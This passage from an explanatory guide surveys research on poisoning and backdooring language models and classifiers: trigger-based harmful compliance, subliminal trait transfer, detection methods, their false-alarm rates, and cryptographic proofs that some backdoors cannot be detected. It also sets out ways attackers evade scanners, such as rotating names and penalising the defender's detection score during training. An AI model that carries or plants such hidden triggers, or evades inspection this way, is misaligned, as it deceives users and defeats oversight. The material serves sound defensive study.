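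The same team then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what the bicycle team does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The success rate depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The Llama model still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger.

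A user therefore can't count on diluting a backdoor by adding more clean data. Training on clean data afterwards may help a little, since in a separate test it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the long safety training that companies give a chatbot before release.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got the opposite result with a different kind of poison. In tests on one Gemma model, the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned rows, and a dataset with 2,000 poisoned rows out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The datasets consisted of ordinary questions with short, harmless-looking answers, and models trained on them became unusually fond of a particular person, religion or country. After training on one dataset, GPT-4.1 named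 Ronald Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

Neither team has tested why the results differ, but the trigger is a plausible explanation. As with poisoned weights, clean rows that never contain the trigger do little to correct a backdoor. A general fondness affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, so every clean row counteracts it, and the outcome depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean rows.

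The two studies also used very different amounts of poison. Souly and colleagues poisoned a tiny share of the data in most of their tests, whereas Draganov and colleagues poisoned every row in their main experiments. Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, but tested it only on a mix of half poisoned and half clean data. Testing it on other mixes would show whether the trigger makes the difference.

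The two results suggest that defenders face two kinds of attacker. Someone who adds a few dozen rows to a dataset with many contributors could plant a backdoor. An attacker who wants to shift a model's general preferences would probably have to write a large part of the dataset, for example by publishing it themselves.

### Reading a sample of the rows

The simplest check is to read some of the data. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 rows, 50 of them bad in a way a reader would recognise, and the user reads 200 rows at random. The sample has a 96% chance of missing any given bad row. The chance that it misses all 50 is about 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%, so the user finds at least one bad row about 87% of the time.

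The same 50 rows are harder to find in a dataset of 52,000, the size of Alpaca, a well-known collection of instructions for training chatbots. Each bad row has only a 0.38% chance of being in the sample, and the user finds at least one about 18% of the time. If 50 rows are enough for the attacker in both cases, the larger dataset requires no extra work from the attacker, but the user has to read far more rows to have the same chance of finding one.

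| Dataset | Bad rows | Chance of finding at least one in 200 | Rows to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rows | 50 | 87% | About 290 |
| 52,000 rows | 50 | 18% | About 3,000 |

Reading 290 rows at ten seconds each takes less than an hour, and reading 3,000 takes more than eight. At that rate, the bicycle team could read all 2,000 of its public messages in under six hours. That is worth doing, because a sample of 200 messages would include a single bad one only 10% of the time.

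These figures assume that the reader recognises every bad row. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures altered by 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the altered pictures when the attack left the labels correct. If a reader recognises only 14% of the bad rows, the 87% chance of finding one in the smaller dataset falls to about 25%. A reader who recognises none of them would miss the poisoning even after reading the whole dataset.

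### When no single row looks wrong

Attempts to recognise poisoned data can fail completely because the harm may lie in a pattern across many rows. In *subliminal learning*, a language model picks up a trait from unrelated text that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 with lists of numbers. Models trained on numbers from a model that favoured owls named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the training.

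*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested the effect on ordinary sentences. One copy of GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software. The researchers removed any paraphrase that mentioned the animal or changed the original meaning, then trained a second copy on 10,000 of the rest. With dolphins, the second copy's preference for the animal was still 19 points higher than after training on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the rise was 18 points.

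A reader comparing these paraphrases with the originals would find faithful rewordings, so the preference must lie in word choices spread thinly over thousands of rows. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals and was not statistically significant for owls. Both copies also came from the same model, and no human checked the paraphrases.

Draganov and colleagues showed that a similar effect can pass between models, including from a Gemma model to GPT-4.1. They suggest that models from different companies learn some of the same associations between writing styles and subjects. The individual rows looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test whether other people would notice anything.

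### What automated filters catch

Automated filters can examine every row and compare rows with one another. They work best when the poisoned rows share something that clean rows lack, and an unusual trigger word is the easiest case. Draganov and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in a suspect dataset and in an ordinary one. On a standard backdoor with an invented trigger word, this comparison flagged every poisoned row and no clean ones. The bicycle team could do the same in an afternoon, but scam messages contain so many odd words that it would probably raise more false alarms.

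A trigger can also be a normal word, which makes counting less useful. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that looks for words with too much influence. The filter trains a small temporary classifier on the suspect data. It then removes each word in turn from the rows with a given label and measures how far the classifier's score for that label falls. If the score for "genuine" drops from 3.0 to −1.0 without a certain word, the word's influence in that message is 4.0. The filter averages each word's influence over all the rows in which it occurs, and discards rows that contain the most influential words. This adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

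The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for the small language model MobileBERT on two of the datasets.

| Trigger | Dataset | No filter | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Film reviews | 100 | 7.6 |
| A fixed sentence | Film reviews | 100 | 0 |
| A certain sentence structure | Film reviews | 67.3 | 38.6 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 99.5 | 66.7 |
| The word "fever" | Medical symptoms | 95.8 | 24.6 |

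The filter worked well against inserted words but much less well against triggers based on structure or style, which don't depend on any one word. An older filter that removes unnatural-looking words did slightly better on rare words, reducing the attack success rate to 4.6%, but reduced the rate for "fever" only to 68.5%.

In these tests, the attacker poisoned 5% to 10% of the data. The filter ignores words that occur too rarely to give a reliable average, so it may miss an attacker who poisons far fewer rows. Afane and colleagues did not test the filter against attackers who know about it.

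Another group of filters examines the numbers that a network produces for each example. *Activation clustering* takes all the examples with the same label, splits their final-layer outputs into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. The method of *spectral signatures* looks for the direction in which the outputs vary most. If *h* is the output for an example, *m* the average for its label and *v* that direction, the example's score is

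((*h* − *m*) · *v*)².

The filter removes the examples with the highest scores. Both methods assume that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the network's internal representations. A later method, SPECTRE, adjusts for the normal spread of clean examples so that it can detect smaller deviations.

Han and colleagues tested two of these filters on training data in which 1% of the pictures were poisoned with a hidden trigger but kept their correct labels. In three of the four attacks, called Wicked, the attacker chose the pictures that would have the greatest effect when altered. The table gives attack success rates in percent. SAGE is the researchers' own filter.

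| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 34.0 |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one attack, but lowered accuracy by five points in doing so. It had no effect on the other three. A user can't tell from the filter's output whether it worked, because it always treats the smaller group as poisoned and so flags some rows even in a clean dataset. Another filter, FLARE, cut the success rates of all four attacks to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

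SAGE did better because the user gives it 20 pictures known to be clean and two known to be poisoned. It then removes pictures that resemble the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones. Against attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures while removing no more than 2% of the dataset. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, it found only half of the poisoned pictures.

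This suggests combining reading with filtering, since a reader who finds two bad rows could use them to search for the rest. In the dataset with 50 recognisable bad rows out of 5,000, a reader who checked 200 rows would find at least two bad ones about 60% of the time. But the reader still has to recognise the bad rows, and Han and colleagues tested the filter only on images.

None of these methods reliably stopped the poison in *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences, including a control that removed 10% of the rows at random. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's chosen subject after training on the filtered data.

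| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of rows at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| A language model that knows about the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Rewording every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| A classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

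Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. Rewording every answer weakened the effect for three of the four subjects, and filtering with the trained classifier eliminated it for Stalin. But that classifier was trained on labelled samples of the poison for the same four subjects, which no real user would have. The language model in the table flagged less than 6% of the rows in each dataset, even though it was given the subject and the method.

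The same kind of filter had caught every poisoned row in several more conventional attacks, so running one is still useful for a small team. For poison that can't be detected in individual rows, Gisler and colleagues suggest identifying the model that generated the data and testing it for unwanted traits. Draganov and colleagues recommend testing the fine-tuned model as well, because direct questions often exposed the version of their attack that had no trigger.

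## Tests of methods for finding a backdoor in a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so filters for poisoned rows don't help. They have the weights, though, and can run the model as often as they like. Ordinary test inputs rarely contain the trigger, so researchers have developed two main ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They search for an input that makes the model misbehave, or they examine the weights, usually by comparing them with those of the published original the model was made from.

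### Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

Most trigger searches derive from Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019. It relies on a backdoor acting as a shortcut to a particular label. Getting a clean traffic-sign classifier to label every kind of sign "speed limit" takes a large change to each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for that label.

For each class *t*, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. It minimises

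loss(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ), *t*) + λ|*m*|,

averaged over a set of clean pictures *x*. The first part is low when the classifier *f* puts the altered pictures in class *t*. The second part is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much it counts. The result is roughly the smallest patch that turns any picture into class *t*.

The method then checks whether any class has an unusually small patch. Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 20, 90, 94, 97, 99, 101, 103, 106, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826 gives 8.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest patch is 80 pixels below the median, so its score is 80 / 8.9, or about 9. Neural Cleanse flags small patches with a score above 2. The recovered patch is a rough copy of the trigger.

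This test needs several classes to compare. The bicycle team's scam filter has only two. Two numbers always lie equally far from their median, so both scores would be 0.67 (1 / 1.4826) whatever the patch sizes. A published encoder has no classes until a user adds a classification layer. The search also works best for small, fixed patches, and it failed against the faint patterns of Poison-then-Hide.

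The search is much harder for text, because a computer can't gradually change one word into another and follow the gradient towards a better trigger, as it can with the pixels of a patch. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. A chatbot also has no short list of classes, so the defender doesn't know what output to search for.

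### What two large evaluations found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested both approaches in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research teams built detectors, and evaluators from NIST and three other institutions tested them on models withheld from the teams. NIST also ran a public leaderboard, and the programme released its datasets to outside researchers. The detectors had to judge finished models, because organisations that use a third party's model often can't see how it was trained.

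The tests covered image classifiers, several language tasks, systems trained by reinforcement learning and, after Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023, large language models. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger searches were arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but they needed a lot of computing power. Analysing the weights was much faster. It worked best on small models when the detector had a set of reference models, and worked less well on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect statistically.

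Detectors did not transfer easily between types of AI, and teams had to do substantial new work to adapt an image detector to text. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

The programme also found that models develop weaknesses resembling backdoors even when nobody has tampered with them. A model trained on images that show cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. A detector that finds such a shortcut has found a real fault, but the user can't conclude from it that anyone tampered with the model.

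In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on recent language models. They made about 800 backdoored models from six open chatbots with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label such requests as safe, answer negatively, or speak badly of one named person. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted copy of the original model.

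The simplest search did best. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, along with the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. They produced strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

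The result for the simple search is an upper limit on what a user could expect, because the researchers put the real trigger in the list and inserted every candidate in the position the trigger had during training. A user could cover all one-token triggers by testing the whole vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, which takes 3.6 million replies, or ten hours at 100 replies a second. Covering all two-token triggers would mean testing 576 million ordered pairs.

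A high success rate also did not prove that a model had a backdoor. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. Hughes and colleagues regard a model that misbehaves this easily as suspicious in itself. Such behavior is a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a chatbot's refusals.

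To separate planted triggers from accidental ones, the researchers measured how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing depended on its weights for a given input. Planted triggers reduced this dependence more than most accidental ones did. Filtering the candidates a second time with this measurement removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the real triggers.

Some backdoors also responded to more than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues tied one to phrases for a US politician, but it responded to the names of two other US politicians as well, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender may therefore find a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. But the attack on a named person inserts no special words into the prompt, so a defender who doesn't already suspect that person is unlikely to find it by trying out different tokens.

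### Using what the model has memorised

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to output likely candidates. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more often and more accurately than their clean ones.

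1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings produces 510 texts, which often include poisoned examples complete with the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur across these texts, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, and keeps the largest group of related strings.
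3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few simple questions, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on 24 more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The score in the third step adds up three signs of a trigger. The first is low attention to the trigger. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and in a backdoored model the tokens of the question draw little on the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. The second is low entropy, which means there is little uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is 3 bits when the next token is equally likely to be any of eight, and zero when it is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes entropy towards zero. The third sign is that the model's normal reply to the question becomes unlikely.

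The main test used 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence. The scanner found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

| Model | Poisoned copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

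In the five misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the texts or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. It worked well with different training methods, including LoRA adapters. It also doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, for example, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Of the 41 models, 39 were trained to respond to the same trigger with the same fixed sentence, and differed only in base model, training method and random seed. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in many models, but much weaker evidence that it finds other kinds. In a harder test, the trigger made models write insecure code, so there was no fixed sentence to detect. The scanner flagged five of six models, counting a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate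 of insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends it as one of several defences.

### Backdoors without a trigger phrase

Other researchers have since tested the scanner, or the idea behind it, on attacks it wasn't designed for. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) poisoned models to mention a chosen name whenever they did a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The task itself activates the behaviour, so the user's message contains no trigger phrase. The researchers ran Microsoft's released scanner unchanged on 18 of these models, and it flagged none. The poisoned models' median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models.

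They also ran it on four models with ordinary trigger phrases, and it flagged two. That sample is too small to contradict the original 36 out of 41, but it suggests that the original rate may not hold when other people use the method.

Part of the scanner did work on the 18 models. The texts it extracted contained fragments of the attacker's content for all 18, and the content itself reached the list of ten candidates for seven. The later steps failed because putting the name in front of a question doesn't activate anything. A person reading the extracted texts might still wonder why the same name kept appearing.

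Extraction can also fail at the start when each poisoned example words the trigger differently, because there is no repeated phrase for the model to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor that responds to gushing enthusiasm for the Harry Potter books, in any wording. They drew 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They used short texts and a single sampling setting, so this doesn't test the whole scanner.

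Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activity to work backwards from a known action to the situation that causes it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Both teams propose comparing the suspect model with a related one. Sun and colleagues need only the outputs of the suspect model and of the original it came from. Their audit gives both models the same text for each of 141 tasks, measures how much their next-token predictions differ, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. For each of these, it collects 90 replies from each model and looks for words that recur in the suspect's replies but never appear in the original's. For example, if 78 of the suspect's 90 replies to a verse-writing task mention Guatemala and none of the original's do, the score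 is 78 / 90, or 0.87. The audit counts a score of 0.60 or more as poisoning.

The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. Many of the misses were models on which the attack had barely worked. The audit was right for 45 of the 53 models that inserted the attacker's content in at least 60% of replies. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning had trained that model to include "make sure" in most of its replies.

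This audit can miss a backdoor if the poisoned task isn't on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker can also evade the audit by spreading the content over several names for the same thing. One attack that rotated five names succeeded more than 60% of the time, and the audit missed it because no single name appeared often enough.

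Haselhorst and colleagues compare the models' internal activity instead. They fine-tune a clean relative of the suspect model to imitate its activity on several thousand ordinary prompts, which presumably don't include the trigger. The clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two should still differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

The researchers then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, though none of those questions activates the backdoor. A person must interpret the ranking, which helps only if some test prompts are close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few such groups. The method probably would not find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters,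 because such a string has no related topics.

### Comparing the weights with the original

If the user has both the suspect model and the original it was trained from, they can subtract the original's weights from the suspect's. The difference, ΔW, contains everything the later training changed, including any backdoor, and the user can study it without running the suspect model.

The simplest version checks the embeddings, because some attacks on BERT change the embeddings of trigger words much more than those of other words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an earlier method that divided each word's change by the logarithm of its frequency. Trigger words scored 0.4353, and ordinary words scored less than 0.1. An attacker can defeat this check by leaving the embeddings unchanged and putting the backdoor in the other layers.

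Khilar's own method covers that case. If training has taught a model to react to a certain token, the matrices that process this token in the early layers must have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Let *x* be the numbers that represent token *k* when it reaches a layer, which the user measures by running the trusted original. The size of the change for that token is

σ(*k*) = ‖ΔW *x*‖,

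averaged over the relevant matrices in the layer.

These values are almost useless on their own, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens most. The values from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range, which comes from several clean fine-tuned versions of the original:

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − average for *k* in clean models) / (standard deviation for *k* in clean models).

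Suppose one token has a value of 9.0, and its average in clean models is 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so its *z* is 0.5. Another token has a value of 6.0, a clean-model average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its *z* is 8. The method takes each token's highest *z* across the first few layers and selects the token with the highest of these values.

This token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were small, with about 360 million weights, and were trained on questions about capital cities. One had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so luck can't explain the result. For one of the two models, Khilar finalized the method before creating any of the backdoors in this test.

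The method outputs a token for every model, clean or not, so a user still has to decide whether the token indicates a backdoor. In a separate test with a threshold, the method flagged none of six clean models. The user can also try phrases that contain the token. Resetting the weights where the method found the trace doesn't remove the backdoor. After Khilar reset them, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

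An attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor. One way is to plant the backdoor in later layers and fill the early ones with random changes of a normal size, which reduced the method's success to 0 of 8. Another is to add the defender's formula to the training as a penalty, so that the model learns the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. This also worked every time, with an attack success rate of 100% and no loss of clean accuracy. In the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.

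### A language model as the reader

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) turns the weight difference into a page of text for another language model to read. A script calculates which tokens the changed weights affect most and lists them in two tables of 40 rows. The language model also gets six example tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It then decides whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

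The suspect models were versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, fine-tuned to write code. In the main attack, a trigger made the model write code that sent its web requests to a different address. The page for such a model might show that the changed weights favour a different ending where the normal address ends, and that none of the clean reference models do this.

| Models under review | Number | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from a comparison of outputs |
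|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, every weight trained | 47 | 40 | 46 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 48 | 0 | 41 |

The reader also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%) from their weights. It seems to have used the right evidence, because it flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change of address, and one when the statement said that the change was intended.

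The last column comes from a check that needs much less computation. It runs the original and the suspect model on the six example tasks, 12 passes in total, and lists the tokens that the suspect model makes more likely than the original does. None of the tasks needs to contain the trigger, apparently because learning the backdoor makes the attacker's address a little more likely everywhere, even where the model still writes the correct one. On fully trained models, the gap between 46 and 40 could be due to chance, but on adapters the output check did far better.

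The experiment shows that the page contains useful evidence, but not that a language model is needed to interpret it. A simple script with fixed rules read the same page and had an average accuracy of 88.8% across cases that did and didn't deserve a flag, compared with 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of model also matters, since a smaller open model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47.

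Subtler attacks were harder to find. From the weights, the reader found 11 of 16 backdoors that used a lookalike address and 6 of 15 that added an extra request, but none of the 12 that changed a single character.

The failure on adapters matters because so many people share them. Adapters can still show traces of a backdoor. Khilar describes detectors trained on hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters that separated the two perfectly for models with 1.5 billion weights. For models with 7 billion, the detectors' score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary user has no such collection of adapters to train a detector on.

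### What a user with one graphics card needs

| Method | Models needed | Other requirements | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The suspect model's weights | Clean example pictures and several classes | One search per class, feasible on one card for a small classifier |
| Token search from *ToxScreen* | The suspect model | A known behaviour to look for and a way to recognise it | Millions of replies |
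| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect model's weights | A chatbot or similar text generator | 510 texts and the scoring of candidates, with no training |
| Task audit | Queries to the suspect model and its original | A list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | About 2.3 minutes per shortlisted task to generate the suspect's replies on a data-centre processor |
| Matching internal activity | Weights of the suspect model and a clean relative | Thousands of ordinary prompts, and test prompts near the trigger | One fine-tuning run per audit |
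| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights of the suspect model and its original | About six clean fine-tuned versions of the original | Under 15 minutes to run the original, plus the clean fine-tuning |
| One-page weight summary | Weights of the suspect model and its original | Up to 30 clean fine-tuned versions, and a capable language model or a script | Mostly the clean fine-tuning |
| Output comparison | The suspect model and its original | A few example tasks and a capable language model | 12 passes with six tasks |

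Running a model takes far less memory than training it. At two bytes per weight, a chatbot with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so a user with a good graphics card can run Microsoft's scanner on it. Matching internal activity requires training every weight, which takes 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. That is too much for an ordinary card, though such a card could train a model the size of the bicycle team's encoder.

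Finding the right original model to compare against is often harder than getting enough computing power. The bicycle team's encoder is supposedly a compact version of a company's model. If the publisher shrank it by removing layers, the two sets of weights no longer match up, and the team can't subtract one from the other. If the description is false, the team may be comparing the encoder with the wrong original. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need the original, but it works on models that generate text, so it suits the team's customer-service chatbot better than its scam filter.

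For the chatbot, the team could sensibly start by running Microsoft's scanner and comparing the model's outputs with the original's on a few dozen typical customer emails. Both checks take few resources, and they test for different signs. The team should repeat both after fine-tuning, this time comparing the outputs with those of the original fine-tuned on the same emails.

### How much a flag tells the user

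A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still wrongly flag as many as one clean model in five, at the usual 95% confidence level. If its true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 21%.

| Method | Clean models | False alarms | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's weight comparison | 6 | 0 | 39% |
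| Microsoft's scanner | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Task audit | 30 | 1 | 15% |
| One-page weight summary | 320 | 7 | 4% |

Even these limits apply only to clean models like the ones in each test. Bulut trained the 320 clean models with the same settings as the reference models, but a downloaded model may differ from the references for harmless reasons.

False alarms matter so much because most models are probably clean. Nobody knows how many models on public hubs have backdoors, but if one in 1,000 does, then 100 out of 100,000 models have one. A scanner that finds 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did in its main test, would flag 88 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it would flag 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 1.7% of the 5,083 flagged models would then have a backdoor. Detecting every backdoor would raise that share to just under 2%.

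Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. At 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms and 88 correct ones, so nearly half the flags would be right. But to show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false alarm rate is this low, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. None of the tests described here comes close. A hub that scanned 3.2 million models at a false alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag about 160,000 of them.

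A single user is in a better position than a hub because they can investigate one flag in detail. If a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 24% of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. The mistakes may not be independent, though, since the same harmless oddity in a model could trigger both scanners.

A candidate trigger is more useful than another score because the user can add it to new prompts and compare the downloaded model's responses with those of the original model. If only the downloaded model starts recommending a certain website or writing insecure code, the user has good reason to discard it, whether or not an attacker was responsible.

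With the same assumptions, the scanner would pass 94,917 models, of which 12 have backdoors, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from one in 1,000 to about one in 7,900. That improvement holds only for backdoors like those in the scanner's tests. The scanner found none of 18 backdoors of the kind that Sun and colleagues planted, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that a model is free of that kind.

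## What theory says inspection cannot guarantee

Each detector described so far caught some backdoors and missed others, so it remains open whether a better one could catch them all. A proof can answer that question for every possible test, within the proof's assumptions. Proofs about backdoors usually work by *reduction*, a method from cryptography. They show that any test that can tell a backdoored model from a clean one could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. If that belief is right, no practical test can tell the two models apart.

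### A trigger that only the key holder can make

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a backdoor from a *digital signature*, the method software companies use to show that an update comes from them. The signer uses a secret signing key to turn a message into a signature, a string of numbers specific to that message. The signer also publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones for other messages.

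The attacker adds a signature check alongside the normal network. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature for that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker encoded in the input; otherwise, the normal network decides. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who then sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval.

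Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler version, in which the model checks *n* yes-or-no conditions and an ordinary input meets all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 128 conditions, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years on average to find one that met them all. But anyone who reads the network can see the conditions and learn how to meet them. The signature removes this weakness, because the network contains only the verification key. It also makes every trigger different, so a defender gains little by blocking the ones already seen. Small changes to many pixels could carry the signature in a picture, but several hundred bits of apparent nonsense would be harder to hide in a short scam message.

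### Testers with and without the weights

How much this proves depends on what the tester can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the tester's access. A black-box tester can only query the model, while a white-box tester also has every weight and the training data.

The black-box proof covers any model. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse) exist, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Even someone with the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so any search for a working trigger would fail.

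But a tester with the weights may not need a trigger to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that such a tester may be able to tell that the model has one, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the signature check as easy to find in the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, which needed much extra computation and stayed hidden only from testers without the weights. The bicycle team downloads the weights, so the black-box proof rules out fewer of its options than it would for a customer of an online service.

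The white-box proof is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change, so training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training on the right data, but replaces the random numbers with others that look random and contain a secret pattern.

In the main version, each hidden unit calculates

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)),

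where *x* is the input, *g* the unit's random weights and *b* a random shift. The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and chooses every *g* so that *g* · *s* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an input then reverses the sign of every unit's output. If *g* · *s* is 2.5, for example, the angle grows by 5π, and a unit that gave 0.8 now gives −0.8. With all the signs reversed, the verdict flips too.

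To notice the pattern, a tester would have to solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are grids of points. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard.

This backdoor uses the same *s* for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find *s* and use the backdoor too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can manipulate such a network even more effectively than its owner can. The proof therefore shows that the tampering is hidden, but not that it gives the attacker any special power.

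### Surviving further training

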